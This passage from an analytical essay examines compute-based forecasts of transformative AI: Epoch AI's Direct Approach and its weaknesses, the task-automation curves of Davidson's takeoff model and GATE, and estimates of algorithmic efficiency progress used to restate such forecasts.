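D = (410.7 / 0.002433)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.67 × 10^18 tokens,

C = 6ND ≈ 1.1 × 10^35 FLOP.

Epoch AI's description of its interactive version gives A as 306, apparently a misprint for 406. Using 306 in this calculation would cut the answer by more than half.

The same formulas give a prediction for Chinchilla.

| | Chinchilla | Central case |
|---|---|---|
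| Parameters | 7 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Training tokens | 1.4 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^18 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| Divergence (nats per token) | 0.247 | 0.0044 |
| Tokens an ideal judge needs | 7 | 400 |
| Tokens a human judge needs | 380 | 21,000 |

A person would recognise Chinchilla's writing as a machine's after about 280 words, which seems plausible for a model of its time. Passing as human for 21,000 tokens requires a divergence 56 times smaller, which takes about 200 billion times as much compute. Under this scaling law, ten times the compute lets a model pass as human for only 42% more text.

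Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. The central case would cost about 2,400 years of global GDP, at Epoch AI's 2023 figures of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and a world economy of $117 trillion a year.

### Where the inputs come from

Both inputs come from polls of Epoch AI's staff. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged their colleagues' answers using either an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate. The slowdown factor has a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289. For the length of text, those percentiles are 3,129 and 141,714 tokens.

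Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the yardstick because it expected software to transform the economy mainly by automating science, according to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*. However, the paper length used in the central estimate is nearly four times the average Epoch AI cites, which is 8.4 pages, or 5,600 tokens by its conversion. Using that average would lower the central estimate to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

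The slowdown factor has even less evidence behind it, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input. Setting the factor to its 15th percentile raises the compute requirement to about 7 × 10^39 FLOP, and setting it to its 85th lowers the requirement to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The requirement falls as the factor grows because a larger factor means a less perceptive judge, whom a weaker model can fool for the same number of pages.

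Barnett suggested a rough way to check the factor against experience. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a factor between 10 and 50. For 21,000 tokens, a factor of 10 gives about 6 × 10^39 FLOP, and a factor of 50 gives about 2 × 10^35. The higher figure is close to his hard upper bound of 10^40. His central range of 10^30 to 10^35 is lower than either figure, so he must have had shorter papers in mind or allowed for the result being an upper bound. A reader of his post applied the same test to ChatGPT and chose a factor between 25 and 75.

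Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment that could measure the factor properly. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it, with rewards for being quick and well calibrated. The experimenters would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge needs. Using several kinds of text would also test whether the factor is constant.

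Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, doubted that human judges are best described as slow. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it and decide faster. He thought people probably also make mistakes, taking some evidence of a machine as evidence of a human. If so, more reading might not make them reliable, and no single multiplier would describe them.

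The two polls alone make the result extremely uncertain. If the inputs are independent and each follows the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that Epoch AI assumes, the compute requirement has a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude. The middle 70% runs from roughly 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP, about as wide as the range of Cotra's medians.

### From an upper bound to a median

The central case is an upper bound because imitating people isn't the only way to be good at science, and Convergence Analysis adds that AI might transform the economy by some route other than science. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, provided the best systems were still deep-learning models that generate one token at a time.

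Its interactive model therefore moves every value closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping five-sevenths of the original distance in orders of magnitude. That fraction is a judgement about how wasteful imitation is. The central estimate falls from about ten orders of magnitude above 10^25 to about seven, or 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP, a reduction by a factor of more than 700. A value of 10^40 would fall to about 5 × 10^35.

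Like Cotra, Barnett and Besiroglu had to reduce the probability assigned to amounts of compute that developers had already tried. In the approximate distribution above, about 7% of the probability falls below 10^25 FLOP. Deleting this part would have left a sudden jump at 10^25, so they treated the arrival of transformative AI as a chance event whose yearly rate roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI then updated the distribution on eight years of runs at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25, none of which produced transformative AI.

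This update raises the median again, though by less than a factor of ten. A rough reconstruction puts the final median between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP. Convergence Analysis got a median of 10^36 FLOP from Epoch AI's separate Python notebook, and suspected that the notebook used different inputs and generated the distribution differently. A median quoted for the Direct Approach is therefore ambiguous unless the version that produced it is named.

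Barnett's personal best guess of 10^32 FLOP is close to the interactive model's result. But he also started from the Direct Approach, then subtracted a few orders of magnitude because it gives an upper bound, so the match isn't independent confirmation. His distribution is much narrower than the two polls would justify on their own.

### Can a low loss still hide obvious mistakes?

The method depends on the premise that a model is competent if its work can't be distinguished from a human's. A judge could use any defect they detected to recognise the work as a machine's, so work that nobody can recognise must have no detectable defects. But the premise applies only if a low loss makes the text hard to recognise, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

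Sempere pointed out that a model's output might be nearly indistinguishable from a person's most of the time but occasionally contain a mistake that gives it away, such as a malformed hand in a picture or an unnatural move in chess. The derivation assumes that the judge's confidence rises gradually to 90% and stops there, but one such mistake could make the judge almost certain. He didn't expect the assumption to introduce much error.

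A worst-case calculation suggests that the error could be large. The loss measures how improbable human text is under the model, but a judge of the model's work needs to know how improbable the model's text is by human standards. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), measures this, and Barnett and Besiroglu's formula uses it when the model is the writer. The two divergences are almost equal in the coin example. But suppose a model imitates people perfectly except that, with a small probability at each token, it writes something no person ever would. Its loss rises only by about that probability. A model could therefore meet the target of 0.0044 nats while making a glaring mistake about every 225 tokens, or more than 90 times in a 21,000-token manuscript.

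Real models also lose accuracy through many small misjudgements, so their mistakes would be less concentrated than this. Some serious errors add little to the loss, however. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training naturally leads models to state falsehoods wherever they can't distinguish them from facts. A false number in a paper may be only slightly less probable than the true one and still ruin the conclusion. Barnett acknowledged the problem of invented facts in his discussion with readers but set it aside.

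Small errors can also build up. During training a model predicts the next token of human text, but when it writes, it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this on four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They compared each model's uncertainty while writing with its loss on human text, which should match if the model is well calibrated. Uncertainty rose as the generated text grew longer, up to the test's limit of 1,024 tokens. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the larger models became miscalibrated at nearly the same rate as the smaller ones.

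They estimated that reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data, at the rate their theory predicts for such stories. Under the scaling law, cutting the data term of the loss tenfold takes only about 3,700 times as much. In their tests, the mismatch shrank faster for computer code. The theoretical upper bound they cite is too loose to rule out a large mismatch in long texts. For a divergence of 0.0044 nats, it allows a mismatch of almost 10 nats by the 21,000th token, while ordinary text has an entropy of about 1.7 nats. The actual mismatch could be far smaller.

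Developers already have ways to keep long outputs coherent. Cao and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced the models' uncertainty but raised their loss on human text. Such a model may be more useful even though it imitates the average writer less well, which supports treating the Direct Approach as an upper bound. It also means that loss on human text is a poor guide to how long such a model can work and stay coherent.

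### Is the irreducible loss really the entropy of text?

One reader objected that E is only the lowest loss that a particular kind of model could reach on particular data, and that another design might have a different limit. Barnett agreed that this was a problem in practice. He said that a sufficiently flexible family of models would approach the true entropy of text, but that the models behind the scaling law probably wouldn't, partly because they could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

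This matters because the required divergence is so small. Barnett and Besiroglu's central case requires 0.0044 nats, while E is usually given as 1.69, so rounding alone could introduce an error of 0.005. If the true entropy were 0.005 nats below E, a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would recognise even an infinitely large model after about 19,000 tokens. Under the scaling law, no amount of compute would then reach the target of 21,000 tokens.

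The assumption that text is stationary and ergodic could also make the target look too easy. Barnett and Besiroglu admit that it isn't strictly true, since a word may depend on something arbitrarily far back. Cao and colleagues offer some support for it over short distances, because the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly over their passages. But a reader of Barnett's post noted that text also depends on events that no document records, such as what happened in a laboratory before someone wrote up the results. He thought ignoring this probably made the forecasts too early. Sempere wondered whether texts containing new discoveries might also break the assumption, because a model can't train on discoveries that no one has made yet.

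### What a convincing paper proves

Even if a model can write a paper indistinguishable from a human's, it may not be able to do the research. Scientists think, run experiments and discard failed ideas before they write, and little of this appears in the finished text. One of Barnett's readers gave the example of equations that describe nature, which can be very short even though a person has to keep many things in mind to find them. Another pointed out that science involves looking at the world, so a model trained only on text might miss patterns that it could learn from experiments.

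Barnett defended the method by arguing that a model can't reliably write high-quality papers, free of fraud and statistical tricks, unless some process behind it carries out the essential steps of research. He also narrowed his claim, saying that the method was mainly meant to predict when language models could reason at a human level over long passages, and that science needs more than good thinking. He questioned the assumption that transformative AI would follow soon after. On this reading, 10^35 FLOP is an estimate of the compute needed to train a capable reasoner, and transforming the economy could require something more.

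The reader who questioned E also argued that important papers go beyond everything written before, so imitating existing papers might only produce fluent restatements of what scientists already know. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggested that models learn the skills behind human writing as well as its surface features. But a new scientific result has to be correct, unlike a new poem.

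A 2025 experiment partially tested the premise. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes a system that can carry out a research project and write the paper without human help. Its developers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold.

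This happened with training runs many orders of magnitude smaller than 10^35 FLOP. The result falls short of the Direct Approach's standard, since people picked the most promising work at each main stage, two of the three papers did less well, and the reviewers were asked to judge quality. Still, it shows that a model can satisfy a few busy experts with a single paper without being able to transform science.

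The Bullshit Machines, a website critical of claims about language models, reports that the system misdescribed its own experimental methods and that non-specialists could easily miss such errors. It also objects that papers only communicate knowledge, and that the knowledge gets its value from the research behind them. A judge who sees only the paper may never learn that the research was done badly.

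A stricter judge, with time to inspect the data and repeat the experiments, would catch more of these failures. Barnett and Besiroglu do allow the judge unlimited time and various tools. But the premise becomes safer only as the judge improves, and a better judge has a smaller slowdown factor, which raises the compute estimate. For an ideal judge, whose factor is 1, the central calculation gives about 2 × 10^46 FLOP, which is higher than Cotra's evolution anchor. The estimate of 10^35 FLOP depends on a judge who misses 98% of the statistical evidence but catches every defect that matters for doing science.

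### Extending the curve

The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, but the Direct Approach applies it to scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) notes that such laws hold only for the kind of text used in training, though it also found regular relationships between losses on different datasets. Convergence Analysis reports that Epoch AI saw no reason why the law shouldn't carry over. Barnett said he would have preferred a law fitted to scientific work but had no data for one.

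Another reader raised the related problem of data quality. The scaling law includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. AI companies have probably already trained their models on all the scientific papers they could get. If they add other material, the average loss may keep falling without the models getting better at science.

Small errors in the law's exponents also have enormous effects this far beyond Chinchilla. Epoch AI's interactive model gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each. Raising both by one standard deviation lowers the central estimate to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and reducing both by the same amount raises it to about 6 × 10^41. These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because a real refit would also change A and B to keep the curve close to the measured losses. Sempere noted that a formula with so many adjustable constants can fit past data without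 reliably predicting the future, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would continue to hold.

Barnett thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but that the existing models were probably worse. The method's main advantage is that researchers can test it on simpler tasks. He and Besiroglu suggested applying it to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing the predicted upper bounds with the compute that programs needed to master each game.

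## Rebuilding the task-automation estimates

Cotra and Barnett each estimated a single threshold, the amount of training compute that would be enough to transform the economy. But some tasks are much easier for AI than others, so AI may become able to do the economy's tasks a few at a time as training runs grow. Two economic models therefore use a curve instead of a threshold. In these models, each task has its own compute requirement, and the curve, called a task-automation distribution, gives the share of all tasks that AI can do at each level of training compute.

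Tom Davidson developed one of them, the Full Takeoff Model, for a 2023 Open Philanthropy report. Epoch AI developed the other, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GATE*.

In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains the idea with Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape that slowly floods. Each patch of land is a task. Its area is the task's economic value, its height is the compute needed to train an AI to do it, and the water level is the compute that developers use. The lowlands flood first and the peaks last. In a threshold estimate, by contrast, the land is a flat plateau that floods all at once.

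Both models measure the water level in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a baseline year. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each physical FLOP counts as ten effective FLOP.

### Davidson's two fixed points

Davidson counts only cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could do remotely. For a plumber, working out why a pipe is leaking counts, but tightening the joint doesn't. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

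He then estimates two points on the curve. His best guess is that AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks after training on 10^32 FLOP, and all of them after 10^36. He calls the difference in training compute between these points the effective FLOP gap. His central value is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from about one to eight plausible.

The lower point, 20%, represents work worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since workers receive about half of a $100 trillion world economy. Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy.

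He also compared three scenarios, in which full automation requires about 10^33, 10^36 or 10^39 FLOP. Automating the first 20% of the work requires three, four and six orders of magnitude less, respectively, or about 10^30, 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP. The scenarios therefore span six orders of magnitude for full automation but only three for the first 20%.

The sources give different baseline years for these figures. Davidson's report gives them for 2020 algorithms. The model's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives the same 10^36 FLOP for 2022 algorithms, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also counts in 2022 FLOP. The same number shouldn't hold for both years, because two years of algorithmic progress should have lowered it. 2020 is the safer reading because Davidson started from Cotra's figures for that year.

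### The evidence for a gap of four orders of magnitude

Nobody has measured the gap, so Davidson estimated it from evidence that he considered weak. Some of that evidence gives only an upper limit. When he wrote, the largest training run had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive work. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude more than that run, the gap can't be larger than that. He also judged that AI trained with 10^27 FLOP, about 300 times more than the largest run, would still automate less than 20% of cognitive work, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

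The history of language models suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI used roughly 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them, which implies 300 × 300, or 90,000, times as much compute. Extrapolated trends also suggested that language models would solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others, and economic tasks vary more than benchmarks do.

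Cotra's horizon lengths could widen the gap further. If training on ten-second stretches of experience is enough for a fifth of the work, but the hardest tasks need month-long stretches, the difference in horizon alone adds more than five orders of magnitude.

Data on human brain size suggested a narrower gap. In the data Davidson used, people with brains 10% larger scored about five IQ points higher. By what he called a heroic extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which seemed enough to span the range from AI that can do a fifth of the work to AI that can do all of it. A model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the training compute, so this gives a gap of two orders of magnitude.

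The gap may also be narrow because companies often have to redesign a job before a machine can take over part of it. If that redesign is hard, an AI may need to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before companies can readily use it for a fifth of it.

Davidson settled on four because a gap below about two seemed inconsistent with how gradually AI had improved with scale, and one much above five seemed inconsistent with the brain data. An outside reviewer objected in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* to combining the evidence this way, because the gap should run from the easiest task for AI to the hardest. The compute needed to go from a weak Go player to a champion reveals little about that range, because AI had already passed the best humans at Go when it had barely started on other kinds of work.

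The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least four, then the gap is at least four, and averaging the two gives an answer that is too low. Some differences might also add up. If language tasks span four orders of magnitude and tasks learned by trial and error require another four, the whole range could exceed eight. With full automation still at 10^36 FLOP, a gap of eight orders of magnitude would put the 20% point at 10^28 FLOP.

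The median gap in Davidson's simulations was smaller, at 3.3, because he discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy.

### GATE's curve

Epoch AI draws GATE's curve as three straight segments on a logarithmic scale of effective compute. Below a starting level of compute, AI can do a fixed 10% of tasks. The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100% at T, the amount required for full automation, and stays there. The default for T is 10^36.5 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^36, and the suggested range is 10^33 to 10^41.

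The starting point depends on the largest training run at the beginning of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7. By default, the rise takes up the last 55% of the distance from there to T, measured in orders of magnitude:

0.55 × (36.5 − 25.7) ≈ 5.94.

It therefore begins at about 10^30.56 FLOP. Between that point and T, for effective compute C,

share = 10% + 90% × (log₁₀ C − 30.56) / 5.94.

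The table compares the two curves. In Davidson's column, the values between his two fixed points are approximate because they assume a straight line. The last column allows for the trained model thinking for longer, as explained below.

| Share of tasks | Davidson (FLOP) | GATE (FLOP) | GATE, training run with maximum inference (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 40% | 10^33 | 3.5 × 10^32 | 1.1 × 10^30 |
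| 60% | 10^34 | 7 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 80% | 10^35 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 3 × 10^36 | 10^34 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points on Davidson's line and about 15 on GATE's. Davidson's line can't continue far below 20%, because it would reach zero at 10^31 FLOP, and systems trained with far less compute were already doing some useful work in 2023.

GATE's initial 10% includes older kinds of automation, so it doesn't mean that AI was doing a tenth of the world's work in 2025. Davidson's estimate of less than 1% covers only AI. Epoch AI chose 10% partly so that running AI would have some economic value at the start of a simulation. Spending on computing had reached about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which corresponds in GATE's equations to automating 10% of tasks. Epoch AI also cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that automation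 changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

The flat stretch at the start is harder to defend. Without extra inference, training compute could grow more than 70,000-fold from its 2025 level before AI could do any additional task. Yet Epoch AI itself cites evidence that recent systems can automate tasks that older ones could not.

The models also differ in what full automation includes. According to Epoch AI's documentation, GATE covers physical as well as cognitive tasks but leaves out obstacles specific to particular tasks, such as the need for robots. Full automation in GATE is therefore a broader target than in Davidson's model, even though the two compute requirements differ by only a factor of three.

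### Longer thinking in place of training

A trained model can often do better if it runs for longer on a problem, for example by generating many answers and submitting the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions and choosing among them improved a model's performance in mathematics as much as making the model 30 times larger.

His requirement of 10^36 FLOP leaves this out. But he estimated that developers who could do such a training run could also run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. If they used some of that capacity for longer thinking, he thought they could automate everything with a training run one to three orders of magnitude smaller, or between 10^33 and 10^35 FLOP. The reviewer analysed one theoretical model of this exchange and found that the exchange stopped working after about three orders of magnitude.

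By default, GATE lets developers substitute inference compute for training compute. They can raise inference compute by up to five orders of magnitude, and every two orders of magnitude of inference replace one of training, so they can save at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, a factor of about 300. The compute on the horizontal axis of GATE's curve already includes this saving, so a training run of 10^34 FLOP is enough to make full automation possible. The hardest tasks would then take 100,000 times as much compute to run as they would after a training run of 10^36.5 FLOP. The figure of 10^36.5 FLOP for the training run therefore assumes no extra inference.

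### Both totals come from Cotra

In both models, the requirement for full automation is an input that users can change, so evidence for it has to come from something other than the models' results.

Davidson explains in a footnote that he took 10^35 FLOP as Cotra's median for transformative AI and added one order of magnitude because he expected full cognitive automation to be harder. The 10^35 figure matches the combined median rebuilt earlier. For his simulations, he shifted her whole distribution up by one order of magnitude and lowered the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the model as a combination of her framework and earlier economic models of automation.

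Epoch AI describes GATE's 10^36.5 as a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, and bases the range on her distribution too. It does not explain how it got the central value, which is 15 to 30 times the rebuilt median. The range is also lopsided, because Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors carry a quarter of her total weight but have medians below GATE's minimum of 10^33. A user who shares her later optimism about short horizons would have to go below the suggested range.

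Another problem with GATE is that Epoch AI measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025, while Cotra's distribution assumes 2020 algorithms. The documentation mentions no conversion between the two.

The closeness of 10^36 and 10^36.5 therefore doesn't corroborate Cotra's estimate. If the human brain is a poor guide to training compute, all three figures are wrong for the same reason. The two models add only the shape of the curve below full automation, and even there they aren't fully independent, since Epoch AI cites Davidson among its sources for where the rise begins.

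In his case for a slow transition, Davidson suggested using the gap to set a lower bound on the compute needed for full automation. He thought that automating 20% of tasks would probably take more than 10^28 FLOP. Adding his central gap of four orders of magnitude gives a minimum of about 10^32 FLOP, and the reviewer's gap of eight would give 10^36. This could provide some separate evidence about the total, because it starts from the weaknesses of existing AI systems instead of from brains. However, Davidson also said he would lower his 20% estimate if he learned that full automation took only 10^30 FLOP, so his two estimates were not independent.

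### Which point on the curve to compare

Barnett's best guess for transformative AI is 10^32 FLOP, four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure of 10^36. However, 10^32 is also Davidson's estimate for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Either comparison is valid only if the level of automation chosen from Davidson's estimates matches what is meant by transformative AI.

Davidson allows that transformative AI in Cotra's sense would need one order of magnitude less compute than full automation, or 10^35 FLOP. On the straight-line version of his curve, that is enough to automate about 80% of tasks. His figure still differs from Barnett's by three orders of magnitude, before any adjustment for the year of algorithms each assumes.

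Davidson's simulations also place Cotra's target, a world economy that doubles every two and a half years, between 20% and 100% automation. The median time between those two points was 2.9 years, and the median doubling time two years before full automation was 2.4 years. Davidson warned that these growth rates are probably too high because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

The economy might pass Barnett's test earlier than that. The test requires world output to exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), because people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1 − x)³ if AI labour is unlimited. Automating 20% of tasks would therefore raise output by between 25% and 95%. That could be enough to pass the test if companies adopted the AI within a single year,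 but if adoption took a decade, output would grow far too slowly each year.

Mixing up the targets can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. In a discussion of Barnett's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a commenter compared his 10^32 FLOP with the median of 10^31 from an alternative run of Davidson's model, a difference of one order of magnitude. The commenter suspected that the difference might be larger, because Barnett's figure was for transformative AI and Davidson's was for full automation. Applying Davidson's allowance to the alternative run gives 10^30 FLOP for transformative AI, two orders of magnitude below Barnett's figure.

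## Restating every estimate for the same year's algorithms

Davidson's requirement assumes 2020 training methods and Barnett's best guess assumes 2023 methods, so part of the gap between them is due only to the difference in years. Dividing Davidson's figure by the factor by which training methods improved over those years removes that part, but estimates of how fast they improved vary widely.

### The conversion

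Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given performance by g every year. Then

C(year 2) = C(year 1) / g^(year 2 − year 1).

Cotra's combined median is roughly 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, that requirement falls by a factor of 3^6, or 729, to 1.4 × 10^32 FLOP in 2026. Cotra expected much slower progress and assumed, for her short-horizon anchor, that the requirement would halve every three years. At that rate, 10^35 FLOP falls by a factor of only 4, to 2.5 × 10^34 FLOP in 2026, about 180 times the figure with yearly tripling.

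An estimate's baseline year should be the year of the methods behind its evidence, which may differ from the year of publication. Barnett and Besiroglu published the Direct Approach in 2023, but they took their scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 experiments, so the baseline is 2022. If efficiency triples yearly, a one-year error in the baseline changes the restated estimate by a factor of three.

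Uncertainty about the rate also carries over into the restated figure. On a logarithmic scale, the conversion subtracts n × log₁₀ g from the estimate, where n is the number of years. If the rate and the original estimate are independent, their variances add:

σ²(restated) = σ²(original) + n² × σ²(log₁₀ g).

Every estimate in a comparison has to be adjusted at the same rate, because using a fast rate for one forecaster and a slow rate for another would create a new difference between their estimates.

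### What Cotra assumed

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. In the text reproduced in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she relies mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Software for a standard set of optimisation problems had improved slightly faster over two decades.

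She chose slower rates than these because researchers could test improvements directly on such benchmarks but had no transformative model to test them on. Her halving times were three and a half years for the lifetime anchor, three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and two years for the other three. She also capped the total gain after 2020, with caps ranging from two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor to five for the evolution anchor.

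Scott Alexander thinks she erred because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with the simplest improvements already made. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Frontier AI is a hard task, so he thinks the rate from the classifier study is too slow.

### Rates estimated from published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. The paper fits a scaling law to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, letting each parameter or token count for more in later models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3).

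At the central rate, six years of algorithmic progress reduce a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to 2.6 × 10^32, and the interval runs from 1.5 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^33. Uncertainty in the rate therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Adding it to an anchor whose standard deviation is already four orders of magnitude raises the total only to about 4.1 by the formula above, so the rate matters mostly because it moves the middle of the distribution.

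By extending the trend, Ho and colleagues also calculated that algorithms had improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they warned that their data contained no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Some methods might work only in large models, and others might stop helping as models grow.

The study's method also assumes that all laboratories are equally skilled at any given date. But the laboratories that spend most on compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, conceded in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this objection might be devastating.

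Ho now thinks algorithmic progress is faster than his study found. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The estimate includes better data and post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text. He called the evidence shoddy and said his guess might change from one day to the next.

Other studies that compare models' abilities also found faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and estimates how much compute alone would have improved the models. The remaining improvement implies that efficiency grew by a factor of four or five a year, depending on which family of models is the reference. The 95% intervals run from factors of 1 or 2 up to 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws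 a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

Catch-up rates are a poor guide to how much training compute transformative AI would need, because they measure how little compute a developer needs to match a model that already exists. The later developer can use distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, and the usual accounting counts only the small model's compute. The developer of the first transformative model will have no earlier transformative model to distil.

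Several well-known figures lie close together near the low end of these estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months from three sources, but they measure different things. The six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Of the other two, one comes from training compute and the other from falling prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of a factor of two to six a year, but it cites a single 2024 study.

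### Rates measured by experiment

Published models differ in many ways at once, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models themselves and changed one component at a time. Most changes made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they estimated a total efficiency gain of less than 100 times for small models.

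They traced much of the missing improvement to the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and nearly all later language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute. In their experiments, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gave the following gains:

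- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
- 3.7 times from the better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found
- 2.6 times from all the other changes.

Together these multiply to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues describe this as 6.5 times less than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found, but the 22,000 counts progress only from 2014. Over the full eleven years, Ho and colleagues' rate of about 2.8 times a year would give roughly 90,000, so the unexplained difference is closer to a factor of 28.

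The choice of reference matters even more for restating Cotra's estimate. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so her 2020 baseline includes the largest item in this list, and only later improvements should lower her figure. Without that item, the remaining gains up to 2023 amount to a factor of less than 10, and developers had probably made some of them before 2020. If all of them came after 2020, the rate of improvement would be 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues give another example of how the measured rate depends on the reference. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays fixed at a factor of two.

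Their totals leave out most improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026) measured these separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

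The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so their product is a reasonable estimate of the total. It comes to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. A 44-fold improvement would reduce Cotra's 10^35 FLOP to about 2 × 10^33.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a lower estimate of progress, a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and model size held fixed. The experiments therefore suggest slower progress than the surveys of published models, though they cover public methods and small training runs and leave out much of the recent work on post-training.

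### Where the simple division goes wrong

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's combined median. Data selection may matter much less at the larger scale. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so its developer has to choose text carefully. Patel and Han suggest that a large model may learn more from a bigger, messier collection, because strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to reread it dozens of times. Improvements in network design could matter more at the larger scale, because many of them keep very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows up in small experiments.

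Gundlach and colleagues' figures have a similar weakness. Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude in compute. Reaching 10^35 FLOP would mean extrapolating by more than twelve further orders of magnitude. They found that early and modern Transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, which gives some reason to use a constant multiplier after 2020. But the Transformers they tested had at most 29 million parameters, and Cotra's central calculation uses 3 × 10^14 parameters.

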